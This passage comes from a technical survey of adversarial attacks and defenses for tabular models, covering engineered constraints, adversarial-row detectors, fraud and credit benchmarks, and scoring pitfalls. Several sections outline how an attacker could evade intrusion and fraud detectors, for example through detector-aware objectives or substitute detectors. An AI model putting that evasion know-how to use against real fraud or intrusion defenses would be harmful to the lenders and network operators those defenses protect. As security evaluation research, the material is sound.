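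Secrecy helps the defender in the left-hand column, but the XOR columns are a poor secret to rely on. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. Replacing the XOR columns means retraining the model, and extracting them may not be hard. The method is public and only 28 of the loan features are editable, so an attacker who could see which rows the check rejected could work through the 378 possible pairs. A lender worried about edited rows would do better with a cryptographic signature, which would also catch the change from $10,000 to $9,950.

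*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this defense that depends more openly on secrecy. Its attack learns a table's rules from sample data, and the paper suggests that a defender could add features whose formulas are too complicated for such an attack to learn. An attacker who designs a phishing page from a list of target feature values would then get an unexpected value in the hidden column, and the detector might still flag the page. But the attacker could adjust the page and try again. An attacker using a black-box search that sends each page through the detector's own software wouldn't need to know that the column exists.

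### What remains when the attacker knows the rule

An attacker who knows the rule doesn't need to treat the new columns as something to search over. Let r be the original columns and H the model. The attacker can vary only r, calculate c(r) each time, and attack

G(r) = H(r, c(r)).

Every row that this attack produces obeys the XOR rule, so the rule offers no protection and the only defense left is G's robustness as a classifier. G could be more robust than the old model, because most small changes don't change the new columns, but it could be less robust for a row close to an average, where a one-dollar change flips four inputs at once.

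On the loan data, this adaptive test would be easy to run. Five features can each be above or below average, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and all ten new columns are constant within each combination. A tester could run an ordinary constrained attack inside each combination that the budget allows. The botnet data has 19 such features, which give 524,288 combinations, so the tester would need a search that moves between them.

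CAPGD already recalculates the installment after every step, and extending that repair to the XOR columns should take little work. CPGD also had a repair step for rules without a usable gradient, so its drop to zero is a bit odd. Either the repair didn't cover the new columns, or the repaired rows exceeded the distance limit.

In the doctoral dissertation *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, Simonetto (2024) concedes that adaptive attacks could breach the approach. The dissertation repeats the 2021 experiments but changes the section's title from "Defending With Engineered Constraints" to "Impact of Constraints Engineering". The new title seems more accurate, since the results show that extra rules hinder two particular attacks, but not that they protect a model.

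### Do a table's natural rules protect it?

Tables already have many rules before a defender adds any. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, measured how well these existing rules protect a model from an attacker who has to obey them.

Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from data using an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that some real row breaks. For example, if no connection in the data uses SSH over UDP, a rule against that combination remains. They chose the most permissive form of rule, to restrict the attacker as little as possible. This produced 5,330 rules for network traffic with 11 features and 1,995 for phishing pages with 10 features.

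Sheatsley and colleagues then attacked neural networks with PGD and repaired the altered rows with a solver that could change up to 20 percent of the features. Before the repair, up to 82 percent of PGD's rows broke a rule. Enforcing the rules restored as much as 34 percent of the model's accuracy, and they concluded that tables with rules are inherently more robust than images.

The scoring weakens this conclusion, because a row that the solver couldn't repair counted as correctly classified. On the phishing data, the solver couldn't repair about 40 percent of PGD's rows. It could repair nearly all the rows from the researchers' own attack, which changes only the most influential feature at each step. The rules and models were the same for both attacks, so the unrepaired rows reflect how PGD works more than they reflect the rules.

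Some of the same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and Papernot (2020) reported misclassification rates above 95 percent on data whose features must obey rules, about the same as on images. They found that an attacker limited to five random features could still succeed.

Later work supports the earlier conclusion. Ben-Tov and colleagues returned to the phishing data with the same method of learning rules. Their attack scales each step to the range of the feature, keeps categories valid, and has the solver change as few features as possible. These are the shares of rows that were both valid and misclassified:

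| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| PGD as in the 2021 paper, reimplemented | 2.8% | 32.4% |
| PGD with better settings | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |

The 2021 paper's own best result was 60.0 percent. The rules stop about one attack in eight, but a defender who trusted the first line of the table would think they stop two in three.

Even 87.6 percent may overstate what a phisher can do, because the learned rules are loose. When Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately broke known rules in a bank's marketing data, rules from Valiant's algorithm caught only 7.9 percent of the bad rows. A stricter kind of learned rule caught 75.1 percent, but it also rejected nearly 12 percent of genuine rows. As a more direct check, the researchers tried to edit the web code of 11 real phishing pages to match the attack's output, and got about 55 percent of the pages past the detector.

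Simonetto varied the number of rules directly. The botnet data has 324 rules that say one statistic can't exceed another, such as a minimum and a maximum. Here is the robust accuracy of VIME, one of the five networks from the previous section, as the tester enforces more of them:

| Rules enforced | Under CAPGD | Under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the 324 | 11.3% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 37.8% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 93.2% | 8.3% |
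| All 324 | 95.1% | 19.0% |
| All 360 rules in the data | 95.1% | 40.8% |

Half of these rules seem to make a fragile network robust when the gradient attack is used alone. CAA still does serious damage with every rule in place. When CAA searched for ten times as many generations, VIME's robust accuracy fell to about zero, so the rules had mostly slowed the search.

STG, another of the five, stayed at 95.3 percent under both attacks no matter how many rules applied, so something other than these rules must be protecting it.

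## Detectors of adversarial rows

An XOR column tests a row against one exact rule. A detector looks for less obvious signs of tampering, usually by comparing the row with honest data or with adversarial examples that the defender has made. If the detector flags a row, the system can reject it or send it to a person. The attacker therefore needs a row that both fools the classifier and gets past the detector.

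### Fooling two models at once

Let x′ be the altered row, L the classifier's loss, s the detector's score (higher means more suspicious) and τ the score above which the detector raises an alarm. An attack that accounts for the detector maximizes

L(x′, y) − λ s(x′)

over all the changes that stay within the budget and obey the table's rules. If the weight λ is too small, the attack finds rows that fool the classifier and set off the alarm. If it is too large, the attack hardly changes the row, which then passes the detector and gets the correct answer. It also helps to replace s(x′) with max(0, s(x′) − τ), because an attacker gains nothing by lowering a score that is already under the threshold.

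For models without a useful gradient, such as decision trees, the attack becomes a search that ranks candidate rows by a fitness function. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that these functions can combine misclassification with other goals. If p(x′) is the probability that a two-class model gives to the correct class, the search could minimize

max(p(x′) − 0.5, s(x′) − τ),

which is negative only when the row beats both models. The tester should put the two scores on a similar scale first. MOEVA, the evolutionary search from earlier sections, could avoid the weighting problem by treating the detector's score as a fourth goal.

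Adding the detector to the objective usually makes the attack worse at fooling the classifier. It can still get many more rows through, as these invented numbers show:

| Attack | Fools the classifier | Detector catches | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 80% | 90% of those | 80% × 10% = 8% |
| Aware of the detector | 50% | 20% of those | 50% × 80% = 40% |

The system stops 92 percent of attempts with the first attack but 60 percent with the second, so a tester who ran only the first would overestimate how well it works.

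### Adv-Bot: splitting features by who controls them

In *Adv-Bot*, Debicha, Cochez and colleagues (2023) attacked systems that look for botnets (networks of infected computers under an attacker's control), then built a detector to stop the attack. Debicha's doctoral thesis, *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (2023), gives the full results.

The data are records of network connections, called flows, from two public collections, CTU-13 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They cover the botnets Neris, Rbot and Virut, plus Zeus and Ares, which the study combines. The attacker can change four values in a flow: its duration, its number of packets, and the bytes sent in each direction. The attack moves these values toward their averages for benign traffic, in steps that grow until a classifier labels the flow benign. It tries all 15 combinations of the four values and recalculates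 features that depend on them, such as bytes per second.

In Debicha's evaluation, the attacker never queries the defender's classifier. The attacker trains substitute classifiers on half of the data, makes adversarial examples against them, and sends those examples to the defender.

The detector consists of three neural networks. The first sees the features that the attacker can change, the second sees the features that depend on those, and the third sees features that the attacker can't change, such as the type of port. The system combines their answers, giving more weight to the networks that performed better in training. Averaged over the four botnet datasets, these are the shares of adversarial flows that the defender's classifier and the detector each caught:

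| Attacker's substitute model | Classifier alone | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 11% | 98% |
| Random forest | 34% | 89% |
| Nearest neighbors | 29% | 93% |
| Average | 24.8% | 93.4% |

The detector's worst result was 84 percent, on Zeus and Ares flows made with the random forest. A simpler detector, which flags a flow when an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one disagree, averaged 92.6 percent. Splitting the features three ways therefore raised the average by less than a percentage point.

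Debicha also reports that the protected system catches 96.9 percent. This figure may describe how well the classifier handles the traffic that the detector lets through. It can't be the share of adversarial flows that either the detector or the classifier stops, because in four of the twelve cases it is lower than the rate for the detector alone.

The thesis gives no separate false-alarm rate. On CTU-13, the detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of adversarial flows it catches) were both about 97 percent. If half the test flows were adversarial, the detector raised false alarms on about 3 percent of clean flows. On a network where one flow in 1,000 was adversarial, it would raise about 31 alarms per 1,000 flows, and only one would be genuine. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani warn in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion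 Detection Systems* that false alarms from intrusion detection systems already cause alert fatigue.

No attack in the study took the detector into account. The search stops as soon as a substitute classifier labels the flow harmless, and the resulting examples are then replayed against the detector. The detector had also trained on examples from the same attack algorithm. Some of those examples may have been unusually easy to spot, because the largest change to the packet count in the Zeus and Ares data was 0.498, and real packet counts are whole numbers.

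The performance of *TAD* (2022), an earlier detector described in the same thesis, depended heavily on which attacks it was trained on. It combines several networks, each of which inspects part of an intrusion detection system. A version trained on examples from a one-step gradient attack scored 95 percent or more against PGD on two datasets, where guessing would score 50 percent. On both datasets, it scored 51 percent against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that fools the model. Training on a mixture of four attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, raised this to 88 or 89 percent, but a defender can't train on attacks that haven't been invented yet.

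### Comparing a row with its new class

Another approach avoids training on adversarial examples. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni et al., 2024) proposes class-specific anomaly detection, which compares a row only with non-adversarial rows from the class the model assigns it. A loan application with two late payments may look ordinary among all applications but unusual among the approved ones. If small changes get it approved, the detector compares it with the approved group and may flag the late payments. The detector could also flag an honest borderline applicant with two late payments.

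Itzhakev and colleagues tried three ways to measure how unusual a row is:

- An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags rows that it can separate from the others in few splits.
- An autoencoder compresses each row and reconstructs it, and flags rows with a large reconstruction error.
- The third method uses SHAP values, which are Shapley estimates of each feature's contribution. It records the lowest and highest SHAP value of every feature among honest training rows of each class, and flags a row if any value falls outside its range.

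They tested four kinds of tree ensemble on three datasets: 4,971 Twitter users labeled as hateful or not, 83,978 intensive-care patients, and 54,825 video broadcasts. Two of the seven attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, query the model up to tens or hundreds of thousands of times per row. The other five attack a substitute neural network and send only the finished row to the real model. They differ in how they choose which features to change. The isolation forest caught these shares of the rows that had fooled the model:

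| Attack | Twitter | Intensive care | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100% | 95–97% | Up to about 25% |
| HopSkipJump | Up to about 50% | 20–30% | Slightly less than Boundary |
| Substitute model, random features | 14–29% | 50–65% | Almost none |
| Substitute model, important features | 0–20% | Under 30% | Almost none |

False-alarm rates ranged from 0.07 to 4.99 percent, depending on the dataset and class. The autoencoder had the same false-alarm rates and usually detected fewer adversarial rows.

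These results follow the same arithmetic as the invented example, although none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. On the Twitter data, the Boundary attack fooled the gradient-boosting model every time, but the isolation forest caught every row. An attack that used a substitute model fooled the same classifier on 85.7 percent of rows. The isolation forest caught at most 20 percent of those, and the SHAP check caught 25.6 percent. Even if the two never caught the same row, about 47 percent of all attempts would get past both. The substitute-model attack fooled the classifier less often than Boundary but was far more effective against the whole system, probably because it changed about 7 features per row, while the query attacks changed about 103.

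Itzhakev and colleagues report that class-specific SHAP ranges usually catch far more than ranges taken over all classes. For HopSkipJump against the random forest on the video data, the rate rose from 0 to 87.6 percent. But a range for one class always lies inside the range for all classes, so it should flag at least as many rows of every kind, including honest ones. The SHAP comparison comes without false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show that the class-specific version is better at telling the two apart. (In 9 of the 84 comparisons the class-specific rate is lower, which shouldn't be possible if both columns use the same rows.)

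A rough calculation suggests that the false alarms could be substantial. A range taken from n honest rows will exclude a new honest row about 2/(n + 1) of the time for each feature, or less if there are ties. The hateful class has about 408 distinct training rows and the data have 115 features, so a new honest row from that class could have up to

115 × 2/409 ≈ 0.56

features out of range on average. The figure for the larger class would be lower. In six of the 28 combinations of attack and model on this dataset, adversarial rows averaged only 0.3 to 0.5 features out of range, which may not be much more than honest rows would.

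None of the attacks was optimized against these detectors. The attacks on the substitute network include a second term that keeps the altered row close to the original, whereas an attacker who knew about class-specific detection would want the row to resemble genuine rows of its new class. Itzhakev and colleagues mention models with built-in defenses as future work.

### Detectors for deployed tree ensembles

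In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) use the model's own trees as the detector. A row follows a path through each tree and ends in one of its leaves. An ensemble has far more possible combinations of leaves than a dataset has rows. Eight small trees trained on 20,600 rows of California housing data had 385,214 possible combinations. Devos and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples end up in combinations that normal rows rarely or never reach.

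Their OC-score counts the trees in which a row's leaf differs from that of the closest training row with the same predicted class:

s(x) = min over r of the number of trees m where leaf_m(x) ≠ leaf_m(r).

Suppose a lender's model has five trees, and an application lands in leaves 3, 1, 4, 2 and 6. If the closest approved application landed in 3, 1, 4, 5 and 6, the score is 1. An altered application whose leaves differ from every approved one in at least three trees would score 3 or more.

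In *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Perini and colleagues tested the OC-score on eight datasets, three kinds of ensemble and four attacks. They measured the chance that a random adversarial row scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results were 0.90 to 1.00 on ordinary boosted trees and 0.85 to 0.99 on an ensemble trained to be robust. This measure covers all possible thresholds, so it doesn't correspond to a single false-alarm rate. Devos and colleagues concede that choosing a threshold may be difficult in practice.

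A small change to an attack's objective can defeat a detector. One of the detectors used for comparison flags rows about which the model is uncertain. Two of the four attacks look for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, which leaves the model close to undecided. On boosted trees, the uncertainty detector scored 0.98 against these two attacks but only 0.63 against the other two, which push the model toward a confident wrong answer. The OC-score achieved 0.94 and 0.97 against the same two pairs. In the 2022 paper, on one dataset of speech sounds, the model was more certain about the strongest adversarial rows than about non-adversarial ones, so the uncertainty detector did worse than guessing.

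These attacks are designed to cause confident mistakes, but none is designed to lower the OC-score. Devos and colleagues prove that adversarial rows have a higher expected score than clean ones, but the proof assumes that adversarial rows land in unusual combinations of leaves. An attacker who knows the defense would look for rows that land in common combinations.

For trees, a tester could write that requirement exactly. Some solvers for tree ensembles use a variable z that equals 1 for the leaf a row reaches in each tree and 0 for the others. To stay within τ of a training row r, the attack only has to satisfy

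M − Σ_m z_(m, leaf_m(r)) ≤ τ,

where M is the number of trees. The solver would have to run once for each suitable training row, which might be slow for a large dataset. A simpler attack could start from a real training row that already has the class the attacker wants, and therefore a score of zero, and move it toward the original while keeping the score low.

The attacker would need something like the training data to calculate the score, but a modest sample of similar rows would probably give a usable estimate. Devos and colleagues found that using a tenth of the training rows as the reference set barely affected detection.

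### A missing test

There seems to be no published adaptive test of a detector for tabular data, either in work on tree ensembles or in anything from 2025 and 2026, so nobody knows how much worse these detectors would perform against attacks designed to evade them. Such a test may exist in the literature on malware or network intrusion, where papers often don't use the word "tabular". On images, redesigned attacks have beaten most of the defenses they targeted, which is a reason to expect tabular detectors to perform much worse too.

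A first attempt at evading both the classifier and the detector would take little work. Attacks like Boundary need only a yes-or-no signal of whether a row succeeds. Itzhakev and colleagues could have counted a row as successful only when it fooled the classifier and raised no alarm, then rerun the attack. In Adv-Bot, the search could continue until a substitute classifier labeled the flow harmless and a substitute detector labeled it clean.

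### If the attacker can't see the detector

Debicha gives a good reason to doubt that network attackers could optimize against a detector. Outsiders can't normally see an intrusion detection system's decisions, and an attacker who sent thousands of test flows would probably get caught. This rules out attacks like HopSkipJump on most networks.

It doesn't rule out attacks on a copy. The attacker in Adv-Bot used substitute models to lower the classifier's detection rate to 24.8 percent without sending any queries. Since the detection method is public, the same attacker could build a substitute detector from observed traffic and adversarial examples they generate themselves. Copying may be harder in practice than in this experiment, where the attacker's data came from the same collections as the defender's. It is an open question how well examples made against a substitute detector would transfer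 to the real one.

The reply is sound under a narrower threat model, in which the attacker doesn't know what kind of detector is in use, can't build a useful copy of it, and gets no feedback. Whether the attacker gets feedback depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it blocks the flow, the botnet's operator may notice that an infected computer has stopped responding. If it only alerts an analyst, the operator learns nothing until someone cleans the machine.

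Silent alarms also make repeated attempts risky. If the detector misses 6.6 percent of adversarial flows and its mistakes are independent, the chance that two flows both escape is 0.066², or about 0.4 percent. The chance is probably higher for similar flows from one computer, and the analyst still has to find the real alarm among the false ones. But a botnet has to keep communicating, so there are many chances to detect it, even with an imperfect detector.

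A loan applicant is in a better position, because the lender has to tell her its decision and she may be able to apply again. A company that sells the same detector to many customers will also find it harder to keep the detector secret, since an attacker can buy a copy and test against it privately.

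## Fraud and credit models: one model, three test protocols

A lender can reject every application that breaks a rule, which is much simpler than running any detector. For example, if the installment doesn't match the amount, rate and term, the software rejects the row before it reaches the model. Researchers usually treat this check as part of scoring an attack, but it is also a defense. A tester can replay old adversarial examples against it or redesign the attack to pass it. *FraudBench* does both on the same models.

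### The benchmark

Zeng and colleagues use four public datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Rows | Positives | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card fraud | 284,807 | 0.17% | None |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payment fraud | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club | Loan default | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Installment formula, inequalities, valid term |
| Sparkov | Simulated card fraud | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, ranges |

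The CCFD columns are anonymous mixtures of the original features, so nobody can write meaningful rules for them, and the dataset serves as a control. The researchers sampled a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that sample for testing, which left about 26,800 test loans but only about ten frauds in the CCFD test set. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

The tested models are a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack is CAPGD, the gradient attack from the section on adversarial training, with ten steps. It can change each column by up to 0.1, which for a numerical column is a tenth of a standard deviation. Two black-box attacks, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, are used for the models that have no gradient. The defenses are adversarial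 training and clipping, and the ensemble is included for comparison.

### Three protocols

Protocol A runs the attack without enforcing any rules. Protocol B takes the same altered rows and discards the ones that break a rule. Protocol C enforces the rules while the attack runs, and has two versions. C1 repairs the row after every step, and C2 also uses a mask to freeze the columns an attacker can't edit.

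If the validity check is the defense, then A is an undefended test, B is a replayed test and C is an adaptive test. (CAPGD normally comes with its own penalties and repairs. Nearly every altered loan under Protocol A broke a rule, so the researchers presumably switched those off.)

One step of C2 is

x_(t+1) = Π(Proj(x_t + m ⊙ Δ_t)),

where Δ_t is the change that the gradient suggests, m is the mask (1 for columns the attacker can edit and 0 for the rest), Proj pulls every column back inside the budget, and Π makes the repair. C1 leaves out m, and Protocol A leaves out both m and Π.

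For loans, Π uses the installment formula to recalculate the installment from the row's new amount, interest rate and term. Suppose a step lowers the amount from $10,000 to $9,800 and raises the installment from $332.14 to $340. Π replaces $340 with $325.50, and the next step starts from that valid row. The attack could still be stronger, because its gradient treats the installment as independent of the other columns. If a smaller loan lowers the risk estimate but the smaller installment raises it, the attack may step in the wrong direction. Computing the gradient through the formula would avoid this.

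For categories, the repair Π sets the largest value in a one-hot block to 1 and the others to 0. A budget of 0.1 keeps the original category's value at 0.9 or higher and the others at 0.1 or lower, so Π always restores the original category. The attack therefore can't change a card type or a purchase category on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, even where a real fraudster could.

### From 3.7 loans to 2,832

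These are the average numbers of test rows that changed the undefended neural network's prediction and obeyed every rule:

| Protocol | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: ignore the rules, then discard invalid rows | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C1: repair after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| C2: repair and mask | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

On the loans, the validity check looks almost perfect in the replayed test, because only about one in a thousand of the rows that fooled the network got past it. Against C2, with the same network, test rows and budget, the check stopped nothing, and the network's answer changed on about 10.6 percent of the test loans.

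These counts include every changed prediction, so an honest borrower whom the network starts to reject counts as much as a defaulter whom it starts to accept. A fraudster gains only from the second kind of change, and Zeng and colleagues don't report the two separately.

Protocol B's overall scores are even easier to misread. On IEEE-CIS, no altered row was valid, so discarding the invalid ones should leave nothing to score. The benchmark still reports 0.433, which is exactly the network's score without an attack. The two scores also match on Sparkov, at 0.626. The program probably put the original row back wherever the altered one failed the check, which would make Protocol B's score little more than the clean score.

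That also affects the model rankings. For Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks first of the three models under Protocol A and last under Protocol B, while XGBoost moves from last to first. Zeng and colleagues conclude from this that the protocol can change which model a bank would choose. It can, but a bank that relied on Protocol B would probably choose the model that performs best when it isn't attacked.

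AURORA's results on network intrusion data show a similar pattern. Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJump without enforcing the table's rules and changed 81.8 percent of the model's predictions. After AURORA discounted invalid and distant rows, this fell to 0.12 percent. A version of the attack that produced valid rows changed 42.9 percent. It applied the rules only after the attack had finished, so enforcing them at every step might raise that figure.

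### Why the mask helps on loans and hurts on payments

It seems odd that freezing columns would give an attacker more successes, as it did on the loans. Dividing the valid successes by the share of successes that were valid gives the total number of changed predictions, and that clears up most of it:

| Data and attack | Changed predictions | Of those, valid |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, no mask | About 2,829 | 2,071.0 |
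| Lending Club, with mask | 2,832.3 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, no mask | About 198 | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS, with mask | 4.3 | 4.3 |

On the loan data, the mask hardly changed how often the attack fooled the network; it only stopped the attack from breaking rules. C1 repairs the installment, but not rules such as the one that a borrower's open accounts can't outnumber their total accounts. Without the mask, the attack could put impossible values in those two columns. With the mask, it could change only the columns a borrower controls, but those were enough to fool the network about as often.

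On IEEE-CIS, the mask blocked edits to columns that the attack needed. Zeng and colleagues explain that a mask protects a model whose predictions depend mainly on information the attacker can't edit, such as a payment company's internal risk features. They call their IEEE-CIS mask conservative, so a fraudster with slightly more control might do better than 4.3.

An attacker who can edit more columns can never do worse, since every valid row that C2 finds is also available to an attacker without a mask. The 2,071.0 is therefore too low for the threat model it is meant to measure. The 93.7 is probably too low as well, because C1 repairs the categories on IEEE-CIS but doesn't stop a count from going below zero. Setting negative counts to zero after each step would easily fix this.

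### Scoring only the valid rows

Discarding invalid rows can even make a model look better under attack than without one. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a row by how similar it is to each training row:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Here K measures the similarity, and training sets the weights αᵢ. The tests on tables used CaFA, an attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues that learns a table's rules from data, and scored only the altered rows that obeyed those rules.

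On data showing which customers buy a bank's product, the neural network's accuracy rose from 87.8 percent without an attack to 90.3 percent under one. A kernel machine's accuracy rose from 89.7 to 91.9 percent under an attack with a larger budget. Both accuracies under attack were measured before CaFA's repair step.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model classifies 88 of 100 rows correctly before an attack and 40 after it. All 40 correct rows obey the rules, but only 5 of the 60 wrong ones do.

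| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all altered rows | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Accuracy on valid altered rows only | 40 / 45 = 89% |
| Valid and misclassified, out of all rows | 5 / 100 = 5% |

Yadav and colleagues score their tables using the measure on the middle line, while Ben-Tov and colleagues used the one on the last line for the same attack. The last measure is better for a deployed system, because an application that the software rejects is a failed attack and should stay in the total. The middle measure can't be interpreted this way, and converting it to the last requires knowing how many rows were valid.

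After the repair step, the same two models scored 84.3 and 85.9 percent, which are at least lower than their clean scores. But these figures still leave out rows that break a rule, so the two models may have been scored on different rows. For a third model, a kernel machine that learns which features matter, the repaired score rises from 66.2 to 70.8 percent as the attack budget grows from 0.03 to 0.075. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so either the set of scored rows changed or the attack's search became less effective.

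Accuracy is also a poor measure on this dataset. About 5,200 of the 45,000 customers bought the product, so a model that always answers "no" is right about 88 percent of the time. A model that almost always answers "no" is also hard to fool, even though it is little use for finding buyers.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the network on the bank and phishing data, and less robust on the income data. After the repair step, the phishing result depends on the kernel machine. The one that learns features was more robust than the network at all three budgets, while the simpler one was less robust than the network at two.

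They are more careful about gradient masking in their image experiments. One kernel-based model of handwritten Japanese characters had 84.6 percent accuracy under PGD but 30.1 percent under a black-box attack with the same budget. They report no such comparison for the tabular models, none of which had a defense.

### What a PR-AUC of 0.105 means

Fraud researchers often avoid accuracy because frauds are rare. On Sparkov, a model that never raises an alarm is 99.4 percent accurate. Zeng and colleagues instead use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The model ranks every row by risk, and the curve plots precision (the share of alarms that are real) against recall (the share of frauds caught) as the tester lowers the cut-off for raising an alarm. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of positives, which is 0.2 on the loans and 0.006 on Sparkov.

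The worst possible score is above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out how far above. Let π be the share of positives among n rows. When a model has caught a fraction r of them, it has raised πrn correct alarms, and its false alarms can't outnumber the (1 − π)n negative rows. So

precision ≥ πr / (πr + 1 − π),

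and the area under that lower limit is

minimum PR-AUC = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π.

With π = 0.2, the minimum is 0.107. The undefended loan network scored 0.105 under attack, the minimum for a dataset with 19.6 percent defaults. So the attack had almost completely reversed the ranking, and the network rated nearly every good borrower riskier than nearly every defaulter.

That is possible partly because the network was already weak. It scored 0.308 without an attack, not far above guessing, so its risk estimates for good and bad loans overlapped a lot and small shifts could reorder them. The benchmark also attacks every test row, including those of good borrowers, who have no reason to make their own applications look riskier. A real attack would therefore do less damage to the ranking.

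### Adversarial training and clipping

The defended scores come from Protocol C2, except on CCFD, which has no rules to enforce. All of these are PR-AUC for the neural network:

| Dataset | No defense, no attack | No defense, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | Clipping, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
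| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

The CCFD figures are too noisy to interpret. With about ten frauds in each test set, the undefended network's score under attack had a standard deviation of 0.262 across the three seeds.

The results for adversarial training on the loans look excellent, perhaps too good. The trained network scored higher under attack (0.316) than the undefended one did without an attack (0.308), as it did on IEEE-CIS (0.453 against 0.433). An attack shouldn't improve a ranking, so the trained networks presumably have higher clean scores than the undefended ones, but Zeng and colleagues don't report the trained networks' clean scores.

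On IEEE-CIS, protection against the attack can explain only about half of the gain from adversarial training. The masked attack lowered the undefended network's score by 0.021, so cancelling it completely would have recovered just that much, but adversarial training raised the score by 0.041. The extra training examples may have produced a better network, although with only three seeds, a difference this small could also be due to chance.

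That doesn't fully explain the loan result, because the attack reduced the undefended network to the lowest possible score and seems to have barely affected the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training either made the network robust to this kind of change or made CAPGD fail without making it robust. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because training and evaluation used the same attack with the same budget, and the evaluation ran for only ten steps. The second explanation has a precedent on Lending Club data, where the network that Simonetto and colleagues retrained in 2021 resisted a gradient attack but not an evolutionary search.

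The tester could report the trained network's clean score, run the attack for more steps, add an evolutionary search such as MOEVA, and increase the budget until the score falls to the minimum. If the score never fell, the attack would probably be broken. Zeng and colleagues list a comparison with MOEVA as future work. They also recommend always reporting clean scores and the number of valid successes next to the attacked score, but their own comparison of defenses omits both.

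Clipping pulls extreme numbers back to three standard deviations from the training average. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether the attack computed its gradients through the clipping, so this could be a replayed, re-run or adaptive test. The distinction probably makes little difference here. A value one standard deviation above the average can move by a tenth of a standard deviation without reaching the clipping threshold, so the change reaches the model intact. If a value is already beyond the threshold, an attack that ignores clipping would waste its change to that value, but each column has its own budget, so the attack can still change the other columns just as much.

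This also means the test doesn't suit the defense. Clipping is meant for absurd inputs, such as the 247,739 that an image attack put into a yes-or-no column in AURORA's tests, so it was unlikely to stop small changes to ordinary values.

On Sparkov, clipping lowered the attacked score from 0.501 to 0.326, most likely because it removes information. Suppose the average card payment is $70 with a standard deviation of $150. Clipping at three standard deviations above the mean turns every payment above $520 into $520, so the model can't distinguish a $600 purchase from a $5,000 one. If frauds tend to be large, the model loses one of its most useful signals, with or without an attack. The clipped model's clean score would show how much of the drop comes from this, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

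On the loans, the undefended network was already at the minimum score of 0.105, so the equal score with clipping doesn't show that clipping is harmless there. A smaller attack budget would leave room to see a difference. Clipping loans one column at a time could also break the installment formula, because it might cap a very large amount and leave the installment unchanged.

### XGBoost and the missing gradient

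CAPGD can't attack XGBoost because decision trees give it no gradient to follow. The attack returns the original row, so the score after the attack equals the clean score. Zeng and colleagues label these results as no-ops and don't count them as robustness. Anyone who took the scores from the results file without that label could mistakenly conclude that XGBoost resists white-box attacks.

Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradient, gave very different results. Without any rules, it brought XGBoost down to 0.179 on the loans, slightly worse than guessing, and to 0.037 on IEEE-CIS. It was less effective on CCFD, where it left XGBoost at 0.774 while HopSkipJump brought it down to 0.002. HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change that works, and it is unclear whether it had the same budget, so part of that gap may come from larger changes.

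The ensemble's results are harder to explain because a third of the ensemble is XGBoost. On IEEE-CIS it scored 0.030 under the masked gradient attack, but 0.063 under Square Attack with no rules or mask. The neural network inside it lost only 0.021 to the masked attack. Zeng and colleagues don't describe how they computed a gradient for the ensemble, so it is hard to say what the 0.030 measures.

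Square Attack ran only under Protocols A and B. The benchmark therefore has no attack on XGBoost that enforces the rules as it searches, and no adaptive test of the validity check for that model. Zeng and colleagues call this kind of model a common choice in production. MOEVA could provide an adaptive test, since it needs only the model's probabilities. For some tree ensembles, a solver can find the worst valid change exactly.

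## Robust decision trees: when the worst case can be computed

A solver can find the worst change to a row because a tree ensemble has a limited number of outputs. Each tree checks conditions such as "amount below $9,900" and ends in a leaf with a fixed number. A boosted ensemble such as XGBoost adds up those numbers. The total changes only when a column's value crosses a threshold, and then it jumps, which is why gradient attacks such as CAPGD fail.

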